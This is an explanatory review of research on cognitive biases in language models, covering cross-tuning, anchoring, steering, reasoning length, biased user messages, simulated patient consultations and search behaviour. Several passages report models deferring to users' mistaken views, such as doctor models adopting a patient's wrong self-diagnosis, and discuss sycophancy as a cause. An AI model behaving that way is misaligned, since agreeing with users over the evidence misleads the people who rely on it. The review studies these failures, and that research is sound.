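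Textbooks and papers about biases are also part of the training data. A model that learned a bias from them should show it most clearly when it recognises the experiment, as gpt-oss-120B did when Bose's prompts named the framing study. It should make few of the errors that people make but rarely write about.

Human raters could add biases after pretraining. If they prefer answers that sound cautious or agreeable, training on their choices rewards errors that sound that way. The example answers in instruction tuning could also contain human errors. Biases from these sources should be weak in the pretrained model and grow with later training, as with the omission bias that Cheung and colleagues found mainly in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1.

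The influence of raters is hard to isolate because developers usually build the reward model, which learns to predict raters' choices, from a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama favoured words about agency, while those built on Gemma favoured words about communion, or connection with others. In one type of reward model, a clear gap between the Llama and Gemma versions remained after training on more than 630,000 preferences. Reward models might inherit cognitive biases in the same way, although these findings concern values.

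A bias could also be a side effect of how models process sequences. Repeating something from the prompt is often a good prediction, so a number in the prompt may make similar numbers more likely in the answer, regardless of what the training text contains about anchoring. Such biases should appear in models trained on very different text, and they need not resemble human ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that next-token training may explain why GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B picked the first option in about 78 percent of opinion questions, compared with 37 percent expected by chance. The researchers accept that only controlled training experiments could confirm this.

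### Before and after instruction tuning

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared pretrained models with their tuned versions on three biases.

The decoy effect occurs when an option that nobody should choose changes the choice between two others. For example, a shopper might switch from a cheap phone to an expensive one after seeing a third that is worse than the expensive one and costs more.

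The certainty effect is an excessive preference for sure outcomes. In one version of the test, the choice is between a 20 percent chance of $4,000 and a 25 percent chance of $3,000. In the other, it is between an 80 percent chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. The second version multiplies both chances by four, so a consistent person's preference should stay the same. If u is how much someone values a sum, and u(0) is 0, then:

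0.20 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000) exactly when 0.80 × u(4,000) > u(3,000)

Yet many people choose the $4,000 gamble in the first version and the certain $3,000 in the second.

Belief bias means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The argument "All diamonds are gems, some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" is invalid, since the transparent gems might not include any diamonds. The error is easier to spot when the argument is about made-up things such as "zint" and "thade".

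The bias score was the share of treatment prompts on which a model chose the target option, minus the same share for control prompts. For the certainty effect, the original GPT-3 scored 0.00, the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 scored 0.24, and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback, scored 0.67. Mistral 7B scored 0.03 before tuning and 0.29 after. Belief bias also rose in all three model families.

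The decoy results were less clear. Adding a decoy made Flan-T5, the tuned version of Google's T5, 20 percentage points more likely to choose the target when the target was the cheaper product, but 18 points less likely when it was the more expensive one. This looks more like a growing preference for cheap products than a decoy effect.

The team also collected answers differently from the two kinds of model. Tuned models wrote out their choice, but pretrained models often replied with more questions, so the team compared the probabilities that the pretrained models assigned to a fixed set of answers. A model that struggles with the task may score low even if it has the bias, as with the pretrained Llama 3.1 in Cheung and colleagues' experiment.

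Later training can also reduce biases. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) contrasts these results with work by Hagendorff and colleagues, who found that the intuitive errors of earlier GPT models were weaker or absent in ChatGPT. Jhaveri and colleagues trained models to look for counterexamples.

### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, asked whether tuning creates biases or brings out ones that pretraining put there. They chose two models with public training data. One was OLMo-7B, which its developers had tuned on Tulu-2, a curated set of conversations between users and assistants. The other was T5-11B, tuned on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. Tuning had moved the two models in opposite directions on two of three biases.

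| Bias | OLMo, pretrained | OLMo, tuned | T5, pretrained | T5, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The −0.32 means that tuned OLMo's acceptance rate was 32 percentage points lower for valid arguments about real things than for valid arguments about made-up things. Tuned T5's rate was higher for the arguments about real things.

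The difference could come from the pretrained models or from the instruction data, since both differed. To separate the two effects, the team tuned each pretrained model separately on each dataset, a method they call cross-tuning. They repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds, for a total of 12 models. The seed determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of the newly added weights, so differences between seeds show how much the results vary by chance.

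The team then scored every model on 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues' tests. If the instruction data causes a bias, models tuned on the same data should have similar scores. If pretraining causes it, models that share a pretrained base should have similar scores. This table gives the scores for five of the biases, averaged over three seeds.

| Bias | OLMo on Tulu-2 | OLMo on Flan | T5 on Tulu-2 | T5 on Flan |
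|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Confirmation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Framing, belief bias and anchoring depended mainly on the pretrained model and changed little with the instruction data. Loss aversion depended mainly on the instruction data, and both models scored higher after training on Tulu-2. Confirmation bias was close to zero throughout, so it provides little evidence about which factor matters more.

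To compare all 32 biases at once, the team treated each model's scores as a point in a space with 32 dimensions. They grouped the points by pretrained model, then by instruction data, and measured how well each grouping fitted. One of their measures was the silhouette score:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The silhouette score compares each model's average distance to the others in its own group with its average distance to those in the other group. Averaged over all models, the score is close to 1 if the groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 if they overlap. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. The ranking was the same when the team used 6,000 scores for individual scenarios instead of 32 averages.

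Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. In their view, pretraining leaves a latent bias in the model, and tuning affects how strongly that bias shows in the answers. This would explain why the pretrained models in both studies scored near zero on most biases but still seemed to determine which biases appeared after tuning.

### How far the cross-tuning result reaches

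The comparison supports the weaker claim that the choice of pretrained model mattered more than the choice between these two instruction datasets. Even that effect was modest. The groups overlapped heavily, with a silhouette score of 0.104, and models with different pretraining were on average only 12 percent further apart than models with the same pretraining.

Chance also strongly affected individual biases. For status quo bias, the three copies of OLMo tuned on Tulu-2, which differed only in their random seed, scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. The team reports that most copies leaned the same way as the original tuned model on 60 to 63 percent of biases, but many of these matches are between two scores close to zero. In the published scores, the original models were clearly biased in 28 cases, and most of their copies leaned the same way in only 12 of them. A bias score from one training run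 is therefore weak evidence about what that kind of training does.

Some of this mismatch may come from the method of tuning. To save computing power, the team used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the pretrained weights and learns a limited change to them:

new weights = pretrained weights + B × A

B and A are two thin matrices with far fewer numbers than the original weights. Freezing the pretrained weights could make pretraining look more important than it would after full tuning. The team also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The copies recovered at least 85 percent of full tuning's gain in general knowledge, but their biases could still differ from those of the fully tuned models. On framing, the original tuned models had similar scores (0.35 for OLMo and 0.44 for T5), and the large gap in the table above appeared only in the copies.

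The researchers partly addressed this problem with six fully tuned models that other groups had built from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Grouping these by pretrained model again worked better than grouping them by instruction data, with silhouette scores of 0.096 and 0.014. But there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even if the division by pretrained model was the best of them, that would happen by chance one time in ten.

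It is also unclear which aspect of pretraining matters. OLMo and T5 were pretrained on different text, but they also differ in size, architecture and training task. The biases may come from human text, or they may be side effects of how the models process sequences. Pretraining the same model several times on different text would separate these explanations, but the team judged this too expensive.

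The experiment also did not test the effects of training on human ratings or training for reasoning, since both datasets were for instruction tuning. All four pretrained models date from 2024 or earlier and are very small by today's standards. Developers now put much more work into later stages of training, so those stages might have a larger effect on current models.

Researchers can also test one model repeatedly as it trains. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) tested saved versions of Pythia 1B and three sizes of OLMo 2, whose later training stages included preference training and reinforcement learning. It found that the models acquired bias mostly early in pretraining. This agrees with Itzhak and colleagues' conclusion, although a general finding about bias may not hold for every cognitive bias.

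### Following an anchor through the model

Anchoring appears even in small models that have had no instruction tuning. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) tested Llama-2-7B and five smaller models (Phi-2, Gemma-2B, Falcon-RW-1B, GPT-Neo-125M and GPT-2) on variants of the wheel of fortune question, such as the percentage of Asian countries in the United Nations. It measured the probability each model assigned to every answer from 0% to 100%, then calculated the model's average answer. Changing the anchor from 10 to 65 usually raised this average. The median shift was about 7 percentage points, compared with 20 in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, though the human figure comes from a single question.

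Human ratings can't have caused this result, because these models were not trained on them. The models may plausibly have copied numbers from the prompt, especially GPT-Neo-125M, which is thousands of times smaller than leading models. It is harder to rule out that they learned the effect from written accounts of anchoring, because all the questions closely resembled the famous anchoring question.

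Valencia-Clavijo also used attribution, which estimates how much each part of a prompt contributes to an answer. The study divided the prompt into the scene, the "higher or lower" question, the request for an estimate, and the anchor. For each possible answer, the anchor's contribution was:

average of [log P(answer with the anchor) − log P(answer without the anchor)]

The average covers all eight ways of including or leaving out the other three parts. It is called a Banzhaf value, after a method for measuring voting power.

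The anchor's measured contribution didn't always match the model's behaviour. In GPT-Neo-125M, the high anchor usually raised the average answer, but its contribution was often smaller than the low anchor's. This may be because the study averages contributions over all 101 possible answers, so an anchor that makes high answers more likely and low answers less likely could leave the average contribution unchanged. This average measures whether the anchor makes numerical answers more likely overall, not whether it pulls them upwards.

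Activation patching changes a model's internal state, whereas attribution uses only its inputs and outputs. Researchers run the model on two prompts, for example one with a high anchor and one with a low anchor, and copy part of its internal state from one run into the other. If the answer changes, that part of the model helps transmit the anchor's effect. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) used this method and located the effect mainly in the early layers. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* found that connections between components explained anchoring better than individual components did. The pathways varied with the model family and with instruction tuning, which suggests that tuning can change how a model processes an anchor.

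### Probes that detected an instruction

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a property of the prompt from these numbers:

probability of "biased" = σ(w · h + c)

Here h is the list of activations, w and c are weights the probe learns from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If the probe works on new examples, the activations contain information that separates the two labels, but it may not be the information the researcher had in mind.

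Huang and colleagues trained probes on all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. In their first attempt, the "biased" prompts contained a bias trigger, and the control prompts added an instruction to think carefully and rely on objective facts. The best probes reached 100 percent accuracy for all four families of biases tested. One did so at layer 0, where the model has barely begun to process the text. Accuracy was also 100 percent for all 30 kinds of judgement bias.

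The results were too good, and the team realised that the probes only had to detect whether the prompt contained the extra instruction, not whether the model was biased.

The team then added a paragraph of "reasoning guidance" of the same length to both sets of prompts. For judgement biases, they wrote in one version that similar past cases are often a reliable guide, and in the other that they are not. Average accuracy was still 97.8 percent, and the team concluded that the models represent biases as distinct directions in their activations.

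This is better, but the two prompts now give opposite advice. The probe may be detecting that advice, since its labels record which prompt the model read, not whether the model's answer was biased. The warning sign from the first attempt also remains. For judgement biases, accuracy averaged 99.8 percent over the 80 layers, so even the worst layer must have scored above 80 percent. A more convincing probe would use one type of prompt and predict which scenarios will produce a biased answer.

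The team also tried to remove the biases by steering, which changes the activations while the model runs:

new activations = old activations − α × v

Here v is the average difference between activations for the two kinds of prompt, and α sets the strength of the steering. Steering reduced the share of biased answers by 26 to 32 percent, but steering in random directions had a statistically indistinguishable effect in all eight comparisons. For judgement biases in Llama, the bias score fell by 0.121 with the learned direction and by 0.111 with random ones. The reduction may therefore come from disturbing the model in general. Steering Qwen against judgement biases also lowered its results on 25 other benchmarks by an average of 19 percentage points.

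*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) gives stronger evidence about training. It studied seven biases in which a cue in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, changes the model's response. Pretrained models almost never followed the cues. Alignment tuning made the corresponding direction in the models' activations three to five times as strong, and changing the activations along that direction affected the tuned models' answers.

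This is the best counterevidence to the claim that pretraining matters most, though it comes from only one family of models. Both results may be right, because sycophancy could depend mainly on later training and framing effects mainly on pretraining. The boundary between the stages is also unclear. Alibaba used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter the pretraining data for Qwen2.5 and to write some of it, so even a "pretrained" model can learn from a tuned one.

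### Setting a bias on purpose

Researchers who use language models to simulate people sometimes want the models to show a particular amount of bias. *CoBRA* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2025) presents a toolkit for this. It covers framing, confirmation bias, deference to authority and the bandwagon effect (the tendency to follow the majority). It measures each bias with two tests based on classic experiments, scored from 0 to 4, where 4 is the most biased.

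Telling a model that it was an economist didn't reliably make it less susceptible to framing effects, and instructions to show anything from "no" bias to "extreme" bias changed the scores by less than 0.26 points on average. Liu and colleagues therefore tried more precise methods on four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Researchers can adjust the strength of a model's bias in three ways. They can write a prompt that sets the bias as a percentage and explains what 0 and 100 percent mean. They can steer the model, either by a fixed amount or by an amount that depends on the context. They can also fine-tune one copy of the model on biased answers and another on unbiased ones, then add a multiple of the difference between the two copies' weights to the original model's weights.

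| Method | Range of bias scores | How well the order held (1 is perfect) | Average change per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with a percentage | 2.57 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Steering, fixed amount | 2.10 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| Steering, adjusted to context | 1.84 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.86 | 0.91 | 0.10 |

The prompt gave the widest range, but the other methods gave smoother control. Framing was the easiest bias to set. Steering covered nearly the whole scale on the disease problem, and settings chosen on an insurance question kept their order when the team applied them there. Confirmation bias in Wason's selection task was much harder to control. Fine-tuning moved it by only 0.91 points, and stronger context-adjusted steering often failed to increase it.

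In CoBRA's framing test, a version of the disease problem, the model sees "will save 200 people" and "will result in 400 people dying" side by side and says which programme it prefers. This measures a preference for positive wording within one question, not a change in willingness to gamble, so a model's score could change without the model showing the original framing effect.

Liu and colleagues state that their toolkit controls behaviour without identifying the mechanism behind it. Prompts, steering and fine-tuning can all produce similar scores, so making a model biased with one of these methods doesn't show that ordinary training causes the bias in the same way.

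## Experiments that alter the conversation or the reasoning time

Experiments on training show how a model could acquire a bias, but a trained model may still be more biased in one conversation than in another. To test this, researchers keep the model's weights fixed and change what it reads before the question or how long it reasons before answering. If the bias changes, the conversation or the reasoning time is part of the cause. Training is also part of the cause, because it determined how the model responds to a biased user or uses extra reasoning time.

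### The dual-process prediction

In dual-process theory, fast, automatic thinking produces biases such as anchoring and framing, and slow, deliberate thinking can override them. People often compare a reasoning model's written reasoning to deliberate thinking. If the comparison is right, a model should become less biased as it reasons for longer. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* instead explains human anchoring as a sensible way to use limited time and mental effort, but this account also suggests that more time to think should reduce anchoring.

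Obada Kraishan's *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (October 2026) tested the prediction with 30 vignettes from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, each a paired prompt about a manager's decision. Five vignettes cover each of six biases: anchoring, framing, loss aversion, availability, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing course of action).

The seven models came from four families. Kraishan compared Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and the thinking version of Qwen3 with the ordinary one. GPT-5.1 had no separate non-thinking version, so Kraishan compared it with the same model with thinking turned off. The reasoning models were limited to 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 thinking tokens. Kraishan ran every prompt ten times, for a total of 12,350 calls.

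Kraishan also recorded how many reasoning tokens each call used, which turned out to be essential.

| Ceiling | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Only Claude's reasoning grew with the token ceiling, and it still used far fewer tokens than the higher ceilings allowed. GPT-5.1 accepts an effort level instead of a number, so it did about the same amount of reasoning at all three positive ceilings. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 ignored the ceilings and kept reasoning even at zero, so Kraishan excluded their zero-ceiling runs. In a study that recorded only the ceilings, GPT-5.1's reasoning would have appeared to differ eightfold between two settings where it actually used 116 and 118 tokens.

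### Longer reasoning without less bias

Kraishan compared models by the size of the bias score, ignoring its direction. In all four families, the reasoning model scored slightly higher than its counterpart. The average difference was 0.031 (95 percent confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074), so it could easily be due to chance.

Random variation also inflates this measure. If individual answers on an 11-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 options, an unbiased model would still score about 0.05 on average with ten runs per prompt. A difference of 0.03 could therefore arise because one model's answers vary more.

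The next test was whether bias falls as the same model reasons for longer. For each model, Kraishan fitted a line:

size of bias = a + b × log₂(reasoning tokens + 1)

Here b is roughly the change in bias each time the reasoning doubles in length, and dual-process theory predicts that it is negative. The estimates were +0.003 for Claude, +0.008 for GPT-5.1, +0.003 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.066 for Qwen3. None was significantly below zero. GPT-5.1's increase was statistically significant, but it mainly reflects the difference between no reasoning and about 100 tokens of it.

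The best evidence against the prediction comes from Claude, whose bias barely changed as its reasoning increased from zero to about 800 tokens. The Qwen3 result is weak evidence either way because it is imprecise. Its estimated slope of −0.066 would remove more than half of the model's bias over the observed range, but the data can't distinguish that slope from zero. The experiment also can't show what happens beyond about 3,400 tokens.

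Switching thinking on can also change the template that surrounds the prompt, so a cleaner experiment would change only the length of the reasoning. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how reasoning models interpret "some" and "or", keeps the weights and template fixed. It cuts the reasoning off at different lengths, or makes the model continue past the point where it would have stopped. The same method would work for cognitive biases. The experiments should cover several kinds of task, because more reasoning did make GPT-5 less likely to accept defaults in the basket game.

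### Five biases that seemed to run backwards

Kraishan's results on the direction of the biases are more surprising. A positive score means the model shifted in the same direction as people do. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if there were no real effect, adjusted for the six tests.

| Bias | Average score | 95% interval | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 | .037 |
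| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | .010 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | .197 |
| Confirmation | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | .227 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to 0.031 | .256 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to 0.005 | .256 |

Only anchoring had an effect in the same direction as in humans. The effects for framing, escalation of commitment, confirmation bias and loss aversion were negative in all seven models, but only framing was reliably negative across vignettes. With five vignettes, an average must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero to be significant, compared with about 2.0 for 30 vignettes, and adjusting for six tests raises this threshold further. Loss aversion had the largest average, but its interval was very wide because the results varied so much across its five vignettes.

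Other studies found more human-like patterns. Malberg and colleagues measured average scores of 0.41 for framing and 0.33 for loss aversion on the full benchmark. *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs* (2025) compared people and eleven models on the same texts and found that the models responded to reframing much as people did, with correlations of at least 0.52. Keshavarz and colleagues found that newer models were more loss-averse than older ones.

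The choice of vignettes could explain part of the disagreement, but it is unlikely to explain a change from 0.41 to −0.34. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found much larger framing effects in military scenarios than in civilian ones, so a sample of five vignettes can easily be unrepresentative. However, Kraishan's framing vignettes came from the same pool as Malberg and colleagues' and gave fairly consistent results.

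The models are also newer. Kraishan suggests that training on human preferences may have made them overcorrect for familiar biases. This is possible, but it would be odd for models from four companies to overcorrect for the same four biases.

The scoring offers a simpler explanation. Malberg and colleagues' basic formula subtracts the treatment answer from the control answer, then multiplies the result by k, which sets the direction. Kraishan reverses the order of subtraction but reports using the benchmark's k as specified. If k kept its original value, some scores would have the wrong sign.

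Suppose a model rates a supplier 6 out of 7 when the control prompt gives the supplier's success rate, and 4 when the treatment prompt gives the equivalent failure rate. Human ratings shift in the same direction. With k = 1, the benchmark's score is (6 − 4)/6, or 0.33, while Kraishan's formula gives (4 − 6)/6, or −0.33, which is almost exactly the reported average. This sign reversal might not affect anchoring, because the benchmark's fuller formula can measure the distance from the anchor. A high anchor that pulled the answer up would then score positive under both formulas.

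This is only a suspicion, since Kraishan may have adjusted k without mentioning it. The code and data are public, so other researchers can check. Until they do, the reversed biases are weak evidence that newer models differ from people. The results on reasoning time are more reliable because they use only the size of the score, not its sign.

Knipper and colleagues found that two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, resisted framing better than other models but did no better on other biases. However, they counted only answers that fitted the human bias, so a model that overcorrected and erred in the opposite direction would have looked unbiased.

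### Restating the anchor

Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This lowered anchoring on all five vignettes that tested for it and in five of the seven models. The average reduction was 0.015, about a tenth of the original effect, and was not quite statistically significant (p = .057).

Kraishan points out that extra reasoning produced no such reduction, but didn't test whether the two effects differed. An equally long instruction about something else would be a useful control, since any added instruction might have drawn attention away from the anchor.

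Earlier attempts to remove anchoring with a prompt also had limited success. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 62 forecasting questions, such as a share price or the temperature at a festival. Asking the models to reason step by step, reflect on their answers or ignore the anchoring hint wasn't enough to remove the bias. Lou and Sun recommend giving the model varied hints so that it doesn't depend on one. Some of the anchoring hints were informative, such as last week's highest and lowest share price, so part of the shift in the models' answers was reasonable.

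### Messages from biased users

Most bias tests begin with the test question, but real users often mention their views first. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) studies whether a biased user message makes the model's next decision more biased.

They chose nine biases from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark and combined each bias in the model's task with each bias in the user's message. With 300 messages for each of the 81 combinations, they needed 24,300. A language model wrote the messages while playing a user with the required bias. Three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Gemini model) then acted as a jury. A message passed if:

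- the jury rated the intended bias at least 3 out of 5
- this rating was at least 1.5 points above that of any other bias
- the message sounded natural, with a rating of at least 3 out of 5
- at least two of the three models could identify the bias without being told what it was.

If a message failed, the writer got feedback and up to three more attempts. No humans checked the messages, and the jury's agreement was only 0.41, where 1 is perfect, so some messages may not express the intended bias.

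The team ran each task with no earlier message, with a neutral message and with a biased one. This allowed them to split the total effect into two parts:

biased − none = (neutral − none) + (biased − neutral)

The first part is the effect of having any message at all, and the second is the effect of the message's biased content. The table shows the average size of the bias score, again ignoring direction, for the eight models, most of which date from 2024.

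| Model | No message | Neutral message | Biased message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.424 | 0.485 | 0.446 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.342 | 0.400 | 0.372 |
| Phi-4 | 0.437 | 0.488 | 0.470 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.367 | 0.414 | 0.407 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |

A biased message raised the score in six models compared with no message. Weerasekara and colleagues present this as their main finding, but a neutral message also raised the score in those six models, usually by more. Compared with the neutral message, the biased message significantly lowered the score in five models and clearly raised it only in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where adding any message had lowered the score. The team suggests that an obvious bias may make a model more cautious.

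The exception was the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. Biased messages made this worse in all eight models. This may be because optimism about a deadline is harder to notice than other biases. The model could also be treating the message as evidence, since a user who expects a project to go quickly may seem to know something about it.

Users generally didn't pass their particular bias on to the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, a message showing the bias that the task tested had about the same effect as one showing a different bias.

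The score may have risen after a neutral message because the extra message made the models more erratic rather than more biased. The score ignores direction, so erratic behavior raises it too. The paper also defines the score in two ways, as a number from −1 to 1 in the main text and as 0, 0.5 or 1 in the appendix, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

### Patients with a diagnosis in mind

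A user who keeps defending the same idea puts more pressure on a model than a single message does. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated patients who had already diagnosed themselves, using 1,273 multiple-choice cases in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o-mini played the patient, and the model under test played the doctor for three rounds before choosing one of four answers.

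In standard consultations, the patient described the case fully and neutrally. In biased ones, the patient believed a plausible but wrong answer, emphasised whatever supported it and played down the rest. The table shows the results for six models from 2024 or earlier.

| Model | Standard accuracy | Accuracy with biased patient | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 |
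| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 |

Conversation alone can't explain these falls, because accuracy in standard consultations was within 6 points of accuracy on the written cases. The models also tended to make the patient's mistake, which accounted for 47 percent of Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors and 81 percent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Zuo and colleagues compare these figures with the 33 percent expected if errors fell equally on the three wrong answers. That baseline is too low, because they chose the most misleading wrong answer for the patient to believe. A better comparison would be the share of errors that fell on the same answer in standard consultations.

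Changes to the prompt helped only a little. Telling the models to consider all relevant medical aspects raised every model's accuracy by 2.5 to 5.5 points. A warning about patient bias had mixed effects. So did an instruction to separate facts from opinions, which lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 7 points. Making the models' output less random didn't solve the problem either, and it lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B's accuracy by up to 13.3 points.

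The most successful remedy was to have o1-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, read the finished conversation and make the diagnosis. With biased patients, this raised accuracy by 10 to 39 points for five of the models and lowered it by 1 point for GPT-4o. Part of the gain came from o1-mini being better at diagnosis in general, since it also raised accuracy with standard patients. The accuracy gap between standard and biased patients is therefore a clearer measure of its resistance to bias. That gap shrank from 39.0 to 14.8 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo's conversations but grew from 8.5 to 12.4 points for GPT-4o's.

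When o1-mini held the consultations itself, its accuracy fell only from 87.2 to 85.1 percent. It may have asked better questions or avoided reinforcing the patient's story, whereas a transcript from another model could already be one-sided. The result doesn't show that longer reasoning protects a model from biased users, because o1-mini differs from the other models in more than its reasoning.

Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that their patients were unusually stubborn and used medical terms that few real patients would. The size of the falls is therefore a poor guide to ordinary consultations.

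### Separating bias from sycophancy

A doctor model might accept a diagnosis that the patient suggests for several reasons. It might be sycophantic and agree because the patient wants it to. It might trust the patient's first-hand knowledge of the symptoms. Or it might have an inherited bias towards the first hypothesis in the conversation, whoever suggested it. Zuo and colleagues suggest that anchoring, confirmation bias and sycophancy may all contribute. The cause is similarly unclear when search agents accept the wrong suggestions that Xiao and Yu gave them.

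The simulated patients also both stated a belief and described their symptoms selectively, and even an impartial doctor may do worse with a one-sided description. The first step in separating the explanations is therefore to present the same medical facts in the same words and order, and change only how the wrong diagnosis, X, comes up in the conversation. Each explanation then predicts a different pattern.

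| How X enters the conversation | Sycophancy | Trust | Bias towards the first hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient hopes it is X but has no reason to think so | More answers of X | No effect | More answers of X |
| A reliable test points to X, and the patient has no preference | No effect | More answers of X | More answers of X |
| A random draw picked X from a list of diagnoses | No effect | No effect | More answers of X |

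Researchers would compare each version with one that doesn't mention X. Suppose a model answers X in 10 percent of runs when X isn't mentioned, 14 percent after the random draw and 29 percent when the patient hopes for it. The first-hypothesis bias then adds about 4 points, and the patient's wishes add another 15. In another version, X could appear as the model's own earlier answer, again chosen at random. If this raised the rate more than the random draw did, the model would seem to favour a hypothesis because it was its own, which is closer to confirmation bias in people.

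Running the same test on a model before and after it is trained on human ratings would also help show where each effect came from.

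## Experiments on people who search or ask questions with AI

Real users can mislead themselves by the way they question a model, in addition to misleading the model as the simulated patients did. Someone who suspects that coffee is unhealthy may ask about the risks of caffeine, get an answer about risks, and take it as independent evidence that the suspicion was right, even though the suspicion shaped the question and therefore the answer.

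### The narrow search effect

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of this loop with 9,906 participants. The studies used Google, ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing and search tools the researchers built.

In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on topics such as caffeine, nuclear energy and gas prices, then wrote a search term to learn more. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated whether each term leaned toward one side. Between 9 and 34 percent of terms did, depending on the topic, and their direction was weakly correlated with the person's belief (0.13 to 0.24). The correlation was 0.34 in another group of 713 people, who each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8 percent of this group said they had searched to confirm what they believed, so most of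 the bias seems to have been unintentional.

Leung and Urminsky tested whether the wording of a search affects beliefs by randomly assigning people to search Google for one of two opposite terms, such as "Nuclear energy is good" and "Nuclear energy is bad". Random assignment should have given the two groups similar starting beliefs, so any later difference came from the search. Beliefs differed in the direction of the assigned term on all six topics, with gaps ranging from 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy. On a seven-point scale, people rated caffeine's health effects at 5.06 after searching for benefits, 3.51 after searching for risks, and 4.43 after searching for both. In a follow-up, everyone saw the same balanced results regardless of their assigned term, and their beliefs didn't differ. This suggests that the search results changed people's beliefs,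 rather than the wording of the term itself.

Answers from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had a similar effect. On nuclear energy, gas prices and crime rates, people who read its answers to opposite queries ended up with beliefs about half a standard deviation apart, even though the answers acknowledged the opposing view. What people search for can also affect their behaviour. In a study of 346 students in the Netherlands, 52 percent of those who searched for caffeine's benefits took home a caffeinated energy drink instead of a decaffeinated one, compared with 36 percent of those who searched for its risks.

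But assigning opposite queries exaggerates the everyday effect, because most of the terms people wrote themselves were neutral. Another study gives a better estimate of its size. Some people searched Google with their own term, while others had to use "caffeine health benefits and risks". On average, people who started one point apart on the scale ended up 0.64 points apart with their own terms and 0.55 points apart with the broad term. The direction of people's own search terms explained only 0.045 of the 0.64 points, or about 7 percent, so beliefs about caffeine persisted mostly for other reasons.

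Bruns (2025), in *No Evidence for Selective Exposure in Search Query Formulations*, reports on Victoria Vziatysheva's study of a Swiss referendum on the environment and the economy. How people intended to vote had no effect on their search queries, but the result they expected did. Research on how people choose search queries is fragmented, according to *Google, How Should I Vote?* (2024).

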